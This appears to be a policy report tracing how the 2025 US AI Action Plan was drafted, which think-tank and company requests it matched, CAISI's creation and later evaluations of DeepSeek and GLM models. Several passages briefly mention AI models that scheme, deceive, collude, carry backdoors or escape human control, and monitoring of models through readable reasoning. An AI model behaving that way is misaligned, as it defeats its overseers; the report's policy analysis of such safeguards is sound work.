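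The arrangement also affected whom outsiders had to persuade. A think tank with a good contact at the Energy Department could hope to change the energy passages, but on most other subjects it had to convince Ball or someone else in the White House.

### Existing powers and budgets

The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions. Ball wanted agencies to be able to start on each one immediately and carry it out with the legal powers and money they already had. The plan could not provide new powers or funds, because only Congress can do that, and OSTP had no money of its own to offer.

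Drafting the plan took a lot of negotiation. In *Navigating AI Policy*, a podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), Ball said the agencies and OSTP worked through the scope of every action. Sometimes an agency explained that there was a better way to do something, and sometimes an action was changed because the agency did not have enough staff or money. The plan did not explicitly ask any agency to move funds from one purpose to another.

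The rule excluded a lot of what outside groups had proposed. Only Congress could create and fund the early warning office designed by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the charity that would raise money for NIST, or ControlAI's licensing regulator. The plan could at most include smaller versions of these that an agency already had the authority to carry out. Studies, guidelines and testing programs fitted the rule much more easily. So a proposal's absence from the plan is not good evidence that officials disagreed with it.

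Ball had to find out which laws allowed each action and how courts and agencies had interpreted them, which helps explain why memo writers should name a legal authority. He compared this to being put in the cockpit of a plane without knowing what the switches did, and he used AI to help with the research.

He also had very little time. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that on their first day at the White House, a lucky staffer might have 20 or 30 minutes to think about a request, such as how another department should spend the $27 million left in its technology budget. By the end of the first month, they would have five minutes at best. A staffer with so little time can use a finished proposal but will probably put aside a paper that only describes a problem.

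Ball concluded that the White House was a bad place to develop new ideas. "You have to come in with ideas fully baked," he told Statecraft.

### What Ball took from the public comments

Ball said he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had recently looked at his notes from February, when he was drafting something for the public request for information, and found them "pretty close" to the plan. In February he still worked at the Mercatus Center, and he seems to have been preparing a response to the request whose results he would later use.

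He read many of the submissions. He told Statecraft that a lot were very helpful and some were extremely useful, including ones with specific proposals on power for data centers, a subject he was still learning about. Groups representing dairy farmers raised questions about AI that he would never have thought of. He wanted to add a section on agriculture but did not find enough proposals he felt sure about.

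Ball told Frazier and colleagues that his team turned down many great ideas from the comments because it wanted a short, focused plan.

Ball said he met hundreds of people from outside government while working on the plan, and possibly more than a thousand. He usually had 30 or 40 unread messages from people who wanted to meet him or have him read something. These contacts might have mattered more than the formal written comments, but unlike the comments, they are not listed in a public database.

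The Paperwork Reduction Act is another reason officials depend on people who approach them. An official who wants to ask more than nine people or organisations outside government the same question must first go through a lengthy approval process, so Ball could not simply have sent every think tank a questionnaire about chip smuggling.

Some of Ball's relationships were older than his government job. The Institute for Progress (IFP) employee who interviewed him for Statecraft had been on his trivia team, and Ball knew why IFP's Tim Fist wanted data centers on federal land. Such ties are normal among people who work on policy in Washington, but they make similarities between the plan and the submissions harder to interpret. If a sentence in the plan resembles IFP's March submission, Ball might have taken the idea from the submission or heard it from a friend a year earlier.

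### How reliable is his account?

All of these interviews and essays come from Ball, so their agreement shows only that his account has been consistent. The Revolving Door Project, which has no wish to flatter him, also calls him the plan's primary author, but it could have relied on his public statements and the press coverage. Ball says that many people contributed and that he was "not the sole author".

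He arrived in April, so he has no direct knowledge of how OSTP staff handled the comments in March. Kratsios, Rubio and David Sacks were formally responsible for the plan and may have made decisions for reasons they did not share with him. He also declined to repeat what colleagues said in confidential discussions.

Ball makes at least one small mistake about dates. He told Statecraft that a single executive order, in the first day or two of the administration, both revoked Biden's AI order and called for the Action Plan. Trump did these things in two orders, three days apart, before Ball joined the administration. Ball's percentages for the April draft are also from memory, so they may also be inexact.

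Ball's memory of where ideas came from is probably less reliable than his memory of procedure, since people often forget who first told them something and may sincerely remember a borrowed idea as their own. But an official who has just asked the public for advice has good reason to say that it shaped the result. Ball instead gave more of the credit to work he had done beforehand, which might sound dismissive to the ten thousand people who had written in. He also admitted failures, calling his first meeting with the agencies a disaster and saying he left partly because others would be better at carrying out the plan.

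Government files might contain better evidence. OSTP is legally an agency, so its official emails are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies can often withhold drafts and internal advice. The April draft would show what the plan contained before the agencies commented. Messages between Ball and the groups that wrote to him might show who suggested a particular action.

### From a memo to a laboratory network

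Ball's Day One memo on materials science is a useful test case because he later had the power to put the idea into federal policy.

To find a better material for a battery, researchers usually try many combinations of elements by hand. In the summary that the Federation of American Scientists published, Ball proposed a faster method:

1. AI models trained on physics and chemistry simulate possible new materials and pick out promising ones.
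2. Robots in a "self-driving lab" make and test those materials, day and night.
3. The results go back into the AI models, which then make better predictions for the next round.

He thought the Energy Department should lead the work because it had supercomputers, AI expertise and a large network of national laboratories.

The Action Plan recommends that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Energy Department, NIST and other agencies invest in automated laboratories that researchers can use over the internet. A scientist writes instructions in software, and machines at another site carry out the experiment. The recommendation covers engineering, materials science, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In 2025 NSF also announced plans to invest up to $100 million in a network of programmable cloud laboratories.

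On the scale of uptake, the idea went from matching text in a strategy to an administrative output, with no binding instruction in between. It would count as a working result if the laboratories produced discoveries that researchers could not have made as quickly otherwise.

Ball wrote both the memo and the plan, so there is little doubt that he brought the idea of automated laboratories with him. His appointment probably mattered more than the memo. He would presumably have known about automated laboratories when he drafted the plan even if he had never written the memo. If he had stayed at the Mercatus Center, someone else would have had to notice his memo among many others.

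Writing the memo may still have been worthwhile. Ball worked out a proposal while he had time to think, and he later found that White House staff had almost no time to think. The memo was also part of the published work that helped make him known, although he says people in the new administration contacted him because of the November essay.

Ball was far from the only person proposing such laboratories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had called for federal support for self-driving labs in January 2024. The Energy Department's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had opened an automated materials laboratory in 2023, so the department already knew the technology existed. In April 2025, while Ball was writing the first draft, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, recommended that NSF set up a network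 of cloud laboratories. That recommendation is closer to what NSF did than Ball's memo, which concerned a different agency and only one field of science.

Ball was also a strategic adviser on AI at NSF during his months at the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project. He could have discussed the laboratories directly with NSF staff, and they could equally have given him ideas for the plan.

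It would help to know whether NSF staff began designing the network before April 2025. If they did, the plan may have endorsed a project already under way. An NSF announcement that cites the Action Plan would not settle the question, because an agency that wants approval for an existing project has good reason to connect it to the president's strategy. Ball noticed that agencies had begun citing the plan to support projects it did not directly call for, and he welcomed this.

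### Do public comments change policy?

Political scientists have studied this question mostly in rulemaking, where they can compare a proposed rule with the final one. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. The more businesses dominated the comments on a rule, the more influence they had.

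Later research suggests that agencies' responses also depend on what commenters ask for. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. The rate was more than half for requests that only sought clearer wording, and much lower for requests to change the policy.

Agencies sometimes adopt a commenter's words. *DOCKET* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 cases in which a comment, a proposed rule and a final rule all addressed the same provision. In 13.8%, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the commenter's concern in its own words. Shared phrasing does not prove that the agency took it from that comment, since several commenters may have used the same phrase or the agency may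 have got it from a meeting.

An agency may also change a rule after a comment for unrelated reasons. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided Environmental Protection Agency rules into 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed. But it also revised 51.5% of the others, and most of its revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. Among obligations within the same rule, the link between comments and revisions was too weak to be sure of.

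Agencies change their drafts for many reasons, so some changes to the Action Plan will match a think tank's memo by chance. A fair comparison would also count the think tank's requests that were not adopted.

An agency's citation of a comment is also weak evidence that the comment had influence. Fan and Yao cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no matching change to the rule. Agencies often cite comments they have rejected, to build a record that will hold up in court. The citations in a rule may therefore overstate how much the public contributed, while the Action Plan, which did not have to credit anyone, could have drawn on comments without citing them.

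Research on AI policy covers what people send to the government more than what the government does with it. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They removed attachments under two pages and copies of form letters, which left 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They then used AI models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

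Universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. About 55% of all self-citations came from 38 commenters of several types.

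Their title comes from the idea that an "honest broker" gives policymakers a wider range of options, while an advocate tries to narrow the choice to one. They see civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source. I think that reading is generous, since a group can cite fifty papers that all support the same policy. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine why commenters cited a source and do not know how the citations affected officials. They also left out requests that led to no government response, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how often the government ignores comments altogether.

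Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, come closer to examining whether officials listened. They compared three government consultations on AI, in Australia, Colombia and the United States. In the US consultation, a Commerce Department agency requested comments on open-weight models in 2024 and received 326. Australia received 510 and Colombia 73. For each consultation, they looked at who took part, what information the government gave participants, how widely it advertised the consultation and whether it showed how it had used the comments.

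They concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure as the draft. The American agency mentioned in its report that it had asked for comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions. The verdict seems harsh on Australia, which published a summary of the comments and linked some of the concerns to planned measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers.

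Aaronson and Moreno can show that a government failed to explain how it used public comments, which matters for public trust, but not that it ignored them. The Action Plan would also do badly by their standard because it does not identify which submissions OSTP used, yet Ball says some of them helped him a great deal.

The closest parallel to the White House's request is probably the earliest stage of some rulemakings, when an agency asks for views before it has proposed anything. *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development* (Naughton, Schmid and colleagues, 2009) examined 36 Transportation Department rules that began this way, drawing on almost 500 comments and interviews with officials. Early commenters strongly influenced what the department later proposed and stopped some regulations they did not want. This makes sense, because a document is easier to shape before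 an agency has written and defended a draft.

The comparison is limited because those officials were working toward binding rules and would have to publicly answer a second round of comments. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) also describes broad and novel ways in which the current administration has cut back public participation in rulemaking, so findings from 2009 may not apply to agencies today.

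The people who answered the White House's official request in March 2025 also did so before Ball joined OSTP and wrote his first draft, but he already had his own notes, which made it harder for them to influence the plan. A group that had talked to Ball in 2024, when he was writing a weekly newsletter and asking readers to criticize it, may have had a better chance than one that waited for the request.

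## July 2025: the Action Plan compared with what was asked

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after the deadline for public comments. Most of it is about faster construction, exports, and the use of AI in business and government. It also has passages on model testing, biosecurity and chip smuggling that resemble what safety-minded groups had asked for in March.

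The plan's text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces without the introduction, does not credit any outside group for its recommendations. Comparing it with the submissions can therefore show only which requests it matches, and deciding what counts as a match takes some judgment. For example, IFP (2025) asked for an interpretability project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, and the plan recommends a research program without giving its size.

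In the table, "adopted" means the plan recommends roughly what the group asked for, and "weakened" means the plan's version is narrower or less demanding. "Absent" means the plan contains nothing corresponding to the request, and "reversed" means it takes the opposite approach. Even an adopted request has reached only the lowest level of uptake, which is matching text in a strategy.

| Request | Who made it | The plan's text | Verdict |
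|---|---|---|---|
| Large research effort on interpretability | IFP | A "technology development program" led by DARPA, also covering control and robustness | Adopted, size not stated |
| AI security research in the national research plan | IAPS | "Prioritize fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness there | Adopted |
| Keep federal model testing and aim it at national security | IFP, IAPS, ARI | CAISI to test frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Adopted |
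| Test foreign models | IFP, ARI, FAI | CAISI to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" | Adopted |
| Develop tests for deception, scheming and collusion between AI agents | IAPS | Nothing | Absent |
| Share threat information with AI developers | IAPS | A sharing center at Homeland Security for critical infrastructure | Weakened |
| Stronger synthesis screening | ARI, CNAS | Required for institutions with federal research funding, with enforcement | Adopted |
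| Study location verification | IAPS, FAI | "Explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" | Adopted |
| Looser export limits for chips with location tracking | IFP | The same sentence, with no change to the limits | Weakened |
| Restrict Nvidia's H20 chip | IFP, IAPS, FAI | Nothing on which chips China may buy | Absent |
| Pilot data center at Security Level 4, or standards for one | IFP, IAPS | "New technical standards" for military and intelligence data centers | Weakened |
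| AI incident reporting | ARI, CSET, Future of Life Institute | Response playbooks and voluntary sharing | Weakened |
| Refuse federal contracts to labs without strong safeguards | ARI | Refuse them to labs whose models show "top-down ideological bias" | Absent |
| Compulsory disclosure by leading labs | FAI | Nothing | Absent |
| Licenses for training and data centers | ControlAI | Nothing | Absent |
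| Moratorium on AI that might escape control | Future of Life Institute | "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" | Reversed |
| Export controls on the most dangerous open-weight models | Future of Life Institute | Encourage open models and leave release to the developer | Reversed |
| Easier immigration for AI experts | IFP | Nothing on visas | Absent |

Most of the adopted requests call for a government agency to study or test something, while most of those left out would have restricted AI companies or chipmakers. The main exception among the adopted requests is synthesis screening, which would require universities and other research institutions to change how they buy DNA.

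### How AISI became CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided the AI Safety Institute's future on 3 June, seven weeks before the plan came out, when he renamed it and gave it new duties. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the change as a break with Biden. In it, Lutnick complains of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but most of the new duties concern national security.

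IFP and OpenAI (2025) had proposed much the same change of direction. OpenAI's submission suggested "reimagining" AISI as part of a voluntary partnership between companies and the government.

| Subject | IFP's request | OpenAI's request | CAISI's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay in NIST | Commerce Department | Stay in NIST |
| Dealings with companies | Use the trust AISI already had | A single voluntary "front door" | Industry's "primary point of contact", voluntary agreements |
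| Compare American and foreign AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check foreign models for backdoors | Not listed as a task | Yes | Yes |
| Report regularly to national security officials | Yes | No | Work with defense and intelligence agencies, no reports required |
| Advise on technical limits in export rules | Yes | No | Collaborate with BIS, no specific task |
| Resist foreign regulation of American AI | No | Yes, elsewhere in its submission | Yes |

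CAISI's duties match OpenAI's request more closely than IFP's. The two things that only IFP requested, regular reports to security officials and advice on export thresholds, are the ones missing from the Commerce Department's list of duties. OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the department listed "malign foreign influence" and "backdoors" together. Officials in Washington often use both terms, so the shared wording is at most weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the list.

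Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security may explain several of these similarities. It had already made AISI the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. In March the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also asked the White House to designate a "primary federal government point of contact" for this purpose. The think tank, OpenAI and the Commerce Department could all have been adapting the memorandum, or the department's staff could have described what AISI was already doing.

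The Action Plan's instructions on testing adversaries' AI repeat the June duties almost word for word. The July text adds little evidence about where the idea came from, because its drafters could have copied the wording from the Commerce Department or originally given it to the department.

The new duties also limit which dangers CAISI studies, since its evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A danger nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a highly capable model escaping human control, fits that description less easily.

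### Matches with many possible sources

Government testing had the widest support of any safety measure in the plan. Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to preserve AISI and build on its testing agreements with companies. On behalf of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) asked for voluntary government tests before and after a model's release. TechTarget reported that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, also wanted to preserve AISI but refocus it.

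The companies had practical reasons for this. The government has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that a company needs to test a model properly. OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws in return, and counted 781 proposals for such laws in 2025 alone. The plan included the voluntary testing but not the full federal override of state laws, which OpenAI acknowledged would need an act of Congress. With so much industry support and a testing body already in place, the administration could easily have reached this policy without any think tank's advice.

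The plan's AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) follows a model that banks, power companies and other industries have long used to warn each other about cyberattacks. If hackers fed false data to one power company's AI system, for instance, the center could warn the others before the same trick worked on them. The closest match in name was Anthropic's request for channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies "similar to Information Sharing and Analysis Centers". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted a pilot program to share information about cyber threats with AI developers, based on existing programs at the Energy Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

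Both proposals were meant to protect the labs, while the plan's center, the AI-ISAC, is for critical infrastructure. The center also differs from the early warning system that researchers from the same institute proposed in 2024, which was meant to collect reports of dangerous new capabilities in AI models. The plan does not require companies to report anything to the AI-ISAC. Homeland Security officials knew the ISAC model well and might have suggested it themselves.

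The passage on synthesis screening has the strongest wording of the safety passages. All institutions that receive federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from providers that screen sequences and customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". OSTP would also help providers share data about suspicious customers. Without such sharing, a customer refused by one provider could try another. The rule would not cover private buyers without federal research funding.

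ARI had asked for a stronger version of the Biden administration's screening framework, which already used research funding to encourage compliance. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, had proposed a screening law in 2023. More importantly, in a May 2025 order on biological research, Trump had told OSTP to revise or replace the framework and add enforcement terms. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that the plan's screening passage "caught a lot of people by surprise", although Trump had ordered much of it eleven weeks earlier. ARI may have helped keep attention on the subject, but its March submission isn't needed to explain the passage.

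The case for a think tank's influence is a little stronger on high-security data centers. The plan calls for defenses against "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That wording is close to RAND's language for its security levels, which both IFP and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had cited. But Anthropic had also asked NIST to write security standards for AI clusters, and Biden's data center order had told NIST and AISI to identify some. The plan omits the most distinctive part of IFP's request, that the Defense Department build and run a pilot site.

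The plan's standards would apply to the data centers where the military and intelligence agencies use AI models, but not automatically to those where companies train them, so a thief might be able to steal the same models from their developers. For private labs, the plan recommends only that agencies "collaborate with leading American AI developers" on protection against hackers, spies and disloyal staff.

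### Where a think tank is the likeliest source

Location verification has far fewer supporters. In IAPS's collection of staff reactions to the plan, Onni Aarne writes that in 2024 he and Asher Brass produced the first full report on the idea. By March 2025, IFP and FAI were also promoting location verification.

AI companies showed less interest in tracking chips. Anthropic's submission recommended four changes to export controls, none of which involved tracking. OpenAI asked for partnerships to develop hardware security mechanisms but did not mention location. Chipmakers had reason to dislike the idea, since a tracking requirement would add costs and might put off foreign customers.

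The main rival explanation is that the idea came from Congress. In May 2025 Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported AI chips. The bill had bipartisan support and a companion in the House. Officials may have included the idea to please Cotton or to head off a stricter law. But Dean Ball says he had drafted most of the plan by late April, and Aarne and Brass's report predates both the draft and the bill. Congressional staff who read the report could also have passed the idea on. Think tanks are therefore the most likely original source, though the evidence does not favor one over the others, which shared authors and cited each other's work.

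The plan says only that agencies should "explore" the method. That is close to the feasibility study that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and FAI had requested. Aarne thought exploration could include a trial with Nvidia on chips in countries with a high risk of smuggling. The plan has nothing like IFP's conditional export controls, which would have rewarded companies for adding the feature.

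Interpretability is a weaker case. The plan puts a defense agency, DARPA, in charge of the research, as IFP had wanted. CAISI and the National Science Foundation would help. The plan also gives a reason similar to IFP's, that unpredictable models are hard to use "where lives are at stake". These similarities make IFP a good candidate for the source.

However, DARPA had started a program on explainable AI in 2017, and the intelligence agencies already had one, TrojAI, for finding hidden changes in models. Anthropic had made interpretability one of its main research areas, and many safety researchers outside think tanks had promoted it for years. The plan's wording suggests its drafters knew this research. It lists interpretability beside "AI control", a term safety researchers use for preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. The plan does not define the term, so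 its drafters may have meant only that a commander should be able to direct the system reliably. The plan also omits IFP's prizes and promises to buy successful methods, though it recommends a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

### What the plan left out

Ball's rule that agencies must be able to act with their existing powers and money can explain why the plan has no licensing system, but it does not explain everything the plan leaves out.

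Immigration is the clearest exception. Officials could have made most of IFP's dozen proposed changes on their own authority, for example by updating the list of shortage occupations or clarifying the guidance for visa applicants. The plan instead recommends retraining for American workers, apprenticeships in trades such as electrical work, and a program for lending AI specialists between federal agencies. Politics explains this choice better than a lack of legal authority does.

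The administration also had some power to make companies disclose information. Biden had used the Defense Production Act for this, and FAI's Samuel Hammond had suggested using it again. Not all of the industry opposed compulsory testing. Anthropic argued that the government should require developers like itself to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. OpenAI wanted participation to be "purely voluntary and optional", and the plan follows that approach.

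Only one of the plan's recommendations deals directly with liability, a company's legal responsibility for harm it causes. It tells officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". This review would tend to reduce companies' liability. But OpenAI did not get the liability protection it had requested for companies that joined its voluntary partnership.

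The plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), although officials had received comments about it. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* argued that nobody, including governments, should develop superintelligent AI. OpenAI wrote that American companies were approaching AGI, and Anthropic expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The closest the plan comes is a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" in its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments. It later warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, and lists cyberattacks, weapons and security flaws.

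Loss of control is not on that list. Including it would have required no new law or money, so the drafters either were not convinced of the danger or chose not to discuss it. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thought the focus on beating China hid a danger that both countries shared. They suggested that the US and China might agree to keep AI systems reasoning in human language, so that people could read the steps and notice problems.

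The administration's actions on Nvidia's H20 chip conflicted with what the groups had requested. The week before the plan's release, Nvidia and AMD announced that they could sell some advanced chips to China (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025, *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*). The plan stresses denying advanced chips to adversaries but does not list which chips. Aarne saw this as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

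The Action Plan also makes no recommendation on copyright, the subject of most of the public comments. OpenAI and FAI had asked the government to protect training on copyrighted work, which their critics opposed.

### Silicon Valley's ideas

The Associated Press concluded that the plan embraced many ideas from technology lobbyists and from the investors who had backed Trump's campaign. The story, published by CP24 as *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025), gives three main examples: selling more American AI abroad, making data centers easier to build, and fighting what Trump's supporters call "woke AI". In an earlier version, written before the plan's release, O'Brien and Swenson traced the agenda to the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires.

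The plan's similarity to investors' ideas is no better proof of influence than its similarity to think tanks' ideas, but the Associated Press had other evidence. David Sacks, one of the three officials in charge of the plan, was a technology investor and a host of the *All-In* podcast, which helped host the launch. He had attacked "woke AI" since February 2024, when Google's image generator depicted America's founders as people of several races. On that subject, he had the power to put into policy an idea he was known to advocate, much as Ball did with automated laboratories.

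The story does not trace the passages on biosecurity, interpretability or location verification to investors. Its conclusion could therefore be right even if think tanks had some influence on the safety passages, which are a small part of the plan.

More than 100 labor, parents', environmental and privacy groups signed a resolution for a "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the Action Plan's release. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which helped to organize the resolution, expected the official plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". The big companies got much of what they wanted, but the copyright and liability requests failed, as did Anthropic's request for stricter export controls. Anthropic said afterward that the plan should have done more to make developers report on safety.

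### Several groups see their own work in the plan

Hammond's response for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), lists the most matches with the plan. He saw his own recommendations in the plan's support for scientific datasets, automated laboratories and "focused research organizations", and in its policies on open-source AI. He said his colleagues' work matched the plan's AI export packages and its approach to permits, energy and federal land. He also noted that he had argued for location verification.

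FAI's connections to the administration make some influence plausible, but FAI was not necessarily the original source of the ideas that match its work. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques had proposed focused research organizations in a Day One memo years earlier. The plan also recommends an AI "procurement toolbox" at the General Services Administration, similar to the online purchasing guide in Clara Langevin's 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists.

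Hammond had less success with his main request. He wrote that he had long recommended basic monitoring of the top labs above all else, and that companies should not be able to omit or delay important information. The plan still allows them to do so. He believed the AI-ISAC would bring prompt incident reports from the leading AI companies, but the plan's text does not guarantee this. He openly criticized the plan's lack of a strategy to protect Americans' privacy from AI surveillance.

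Other organisations made similar claims. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the recommendations reflect its submission. IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* lists location verification and research on AI security among the priorities it had recommended. The Institute for Security and Technology was "heartened" to see its issues in Trump's AI orders (IST 2025). The resemblances may all be real, since several groups had asked for the same things. But none of these statements names an official who used the organisation's proposal, and such claims help an organisation show its donors or customers that it has influence.

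### Reactions from safety-minded groups

Many of the groups had expected worse. Brad Carson of ARI called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute called parts of it a "step in the right direction", but he told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control and "at best a start".

In his fuller statement, which appears in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), Carson described the approach as more oversight of AI with few firm rules. He welcomed the sections on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and incident response, but objected to the pressure on states that regulate AI. The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related funds, and to limit that funding if the laws might make it less effective.

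Charlie Bullock of LawAI was less worried about this. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), he pointed out that it was hard to find any significant AI-related federal funding for states, so the federal government had little to withhold. He preferred the plan's approach to the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security expected the threat to grow, because agencies could interpret "AI-related" broadly as they used AI in more of their programs.

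Bullock also highlighted the passages on model testing, interpretability and export controls, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and what agencies did. Transformer pointed out that better tests are of little use if companies do not run them, and the plan does not require them to. The publication also noted that it was unclear how much the government would spend on interpretability and robustness.

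Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan, which was encouraging for a body that had seemed close to being abolished. But the plan gave CAISI more work without a larger budget, and a later secretary could close it because Congress had not written it into law.

On the day of the release, Trump signed three executive orders on exports, data center permits and ideological bias in AI. Jenny Marron, the institute's policy director, noted that none of them required agencies to carry out the plan's security recommendations, and warned that agencies with shrinking budgets and staff would have to prioritize.

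## August 2025 to December 2026: what agencies carried out

The Wilson Center's audit split the AI Action Plan into 103 recommendations (the usual count is "more than 90") and sorted them by what the public record showed. It found that by 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan came out, agencies had completed a public output for seven of them.

| Status | Number | Share | What it counts |
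|---|---|---|---|
| Completed public output | 7 | 7% | An agency has issued or launched what the plan asked for |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% | Some of it exists and the rest does not |
| In progress | 9 | 9% | Work has started but has less to show |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% | Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has acted |

The General Services Administration (GSA) gave agencies the set of AI purchasing tools that the plan had recommended. But the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including GSA itself, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

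The national program that gives researchers access to computing power has supported more than 600 research teams. The plan also included a proposal for a financial market in which people could buy computing power in advance, but the government has not created one.

Some of the work on the 33 unverifiable recommendations may be secret, so they are not necessarily failures. Even if agencies did nothing about any of them, they had started on 70 of the 103 recommendations.

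Agencies score better on publishing documents than on building facilities because one agency can usually produce a document with its own staff, while a power line needs money from Congress, permits, a utility and several years. The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion for grid upgrades, but the Wilson Center found no new transmission capacity yet. The audit counts each recommendation once, however hard it is to carry out, so an agency can raise the total fastest by doing the easy ones.

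### Britain's higher score

In January 2026, the UK government reported in its one-year update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments, or 76%. This does not show that Britain did ten times as well as the United States.

The British government was assessing its own progress. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, the prime minister's data science team built the dashboard that tracks the commitments. The Wilson Center was an outside assessor and gave credit only for what it could verify publicly.

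The two also had different standards for success. Britain had designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centers get help with planning and power, but its update lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as remaining work. The Wilson Center would probably have called that partial progress. Counting partial progress raises the American score from 7% to 59%.

Some of the British commitments had produced working facilities, such as the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The British government had also provided new money for its plan, including £240 million for its AI Security Institute, whereas Dean Ball had to write the American plan to fit agencies' existing budgets.

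### CAISI tests Chinese models

Several groups had asked the government to keep its testing body and have it examine foreign models. That body, CAISI, has published several such evaluations, starting in 2025 with a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The study found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

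In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of about two months.

The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, which makes the model look better than it is. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

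To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and converts the abilities into scores. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, a gap that size gives GPT-5.5 a better than 90% chance.

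In the same evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks used to compare costs.

GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was closer to the frontier. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

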